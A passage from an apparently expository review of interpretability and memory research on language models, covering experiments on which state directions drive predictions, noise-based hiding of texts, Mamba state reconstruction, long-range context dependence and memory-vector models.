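Swapping components between 25 pairs of texts gave a similar result. Replacing a state's component in the sensitive directions with the other text's component moved the prediction by only 0.03 nats. Replacing the rest of the state instead left the prediction 0.59 nats from the other text's prediction and 5.91 nats from the original one. The part of the state that contained most of the distance between contexts also determined most of the prediction. Bell first interpreted the results as evidence for separate identity and behaviour channels, but later abandoned that interpretation.

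The directions are unreliable because Bell estimated them for Mistral-7B from only 200 texts. In a check on two separate sets of 200 texts, the directions from one set accounted for 99% of the squared gradients in that set but only 7% in the other. So the directions were mostly specific to the sample, and deleting 128 nearly arbitrary directions out of 4,096 might have little effect anyway.

Bell tested smaller modern models on 2,000 texts and found the same pattern as in Mistral-7B. GPT-2 Small showed the opposite pattern. Deleting the component in the sensitive directions changed its prediction by 5.85 nats, while deleting the rest changed it by 2.97. These experiments don't establish a general rule about where predictive information lies.

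Bell's attempts to hide texts with noise are better evidence that the directions that identify a text overlap with those the model uses for prediction. Bell tested 1,536 combinations of Gaussian noise, model and layer, and none met both criteria for success: the model had to keep its original top prediction at least half the time, and an attacker who knew the shape of the noise had to identify the text at most half the time. If predictions didn't depend on the directions that identify a text, strong noise in those directions could have hidden the text while leaving the predictions intact.

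Bell could separate the two functions by changing the architecture. In one new model, only 128 of the 768 coordinates fed the output head, while the other 640 served mainly as memory. Noise could then hide texts while making predictions only moderately worse. But the new model's loss was 5.80 nats, compared with 4.23 for an ordinary model of the same size after the same number of training steps.

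### When the model can't look back

Mamba is a family of recurrent language models, so any information a model uses later must be in the fixed-size state it carries from token to token.

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (December 2025), Hossain, Logan and colleagues tested what this state preserves. A frozen Mamba model processed a text, and they trained a second Mamba model to reproduce the text, starting from the first model's state. They scored the overlap between the original and the reproduction from 0 to 100. The smallest model, with 130 million parameters, scored 98.6 on four-token texts, 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally did better on long texts.

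These scores aren't directly comparable with Badger's. Mamba's state includes a recurrent state from every layer, so it is much larger than one final-layer vector. The overlap score also gives credit for a word in the wrong position.

Reconstruction accuracy varied with the content of the text. In 256-token passages of news text, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names, while those of a model with 1.4 billion parameters omitted 22.7% and 12.3%. On other 256-token texts, the smallest model scored 59.7 for tweets in African American Vernacular English and 65.3 for their Standard American English versions, but only 0.5 for random sequences of number tokens. When a text consisted of one repeated token, the decoder usually reproduced the token but repeated it the wrong number of times.

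Hossain and colleagues suggest that Mamba forgets numbers partly because each one is rare in its training data. In a sample, each distinct number occurred about 14 times on average, compared with about 16,000 times for each determiner, such as "the".

The errors could also come from the decoder. Because it is a language model, it can often predict "the" from the surrounding words even if the state contains no trace of it, but it can't predict an arbitrary number this way. Słowikowski and Majewski's method, which makes no such predictions, had the opposite pattern of errors, with "the" among the hardest tokens to recover and digits among the easiest. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may cause some omissions.

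In an earlier study, *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) measured dependence on distant text without a decoder. They shuffled the tokens in a long opening passage and measured how much the states of later tokens changed direction. Those states depended mainly on nearby text in fully recurrent models, but reflected more of the whole sequence in models that combined recurrence with attention.

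They also varied one setting of a transformer's position encoding and found versions with the same prediction error but very different accuracy at retrieving facts from long texts. These texts were longer than those in training, so the finding may not apply to texts of the usual length. But it suggests that two models with the same prediction error can differ greatly in how they use distant context.

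Badger tried to make single vectors more useful by making a transformer depend on them. In these "memory models", an encoder compresses each 256-token chunk into one vector, and a decoder reads those vectors in place of the earlier tokens. Next-token training still produced vectors with little recoverable information. When the decoder had to copy a 512-token passage from memory, it predicted 43.7% of the tokens correctly, barely more than the 43.2% it got on ordinary new text.

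Training on the copying loss together with the next-token loss raised copying accuracy to 86.1%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell only to 42.1%. In this copying task, the decoder could see the correct preceding tokens of the copy. A model trained on a harder version, in which the decoder had to rely on the memory vectors alone, reached 50.6%.

In one comparison, the combined training also raised the code completion score from 13.2 to 16.5 and the summarisation score from 2.9 to 3.4. But scores on questions about multiple documents didn't improve, and several general language scores fell slightly.

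A vector that contains nearly all of the input may still not help a model that hasn't learned to read it. Badger trained a decoder to copy the input from a frozen autoencoder's vectors, but at first the decoder did no better than with uninformative vectors. Badger suspects the decoder had learned to predict from the preceding tokens, which was easier, and ignore the vectors. Copying improved only after an initial training stage in which the decoder had no tokens to rely on and had to use the vectors.
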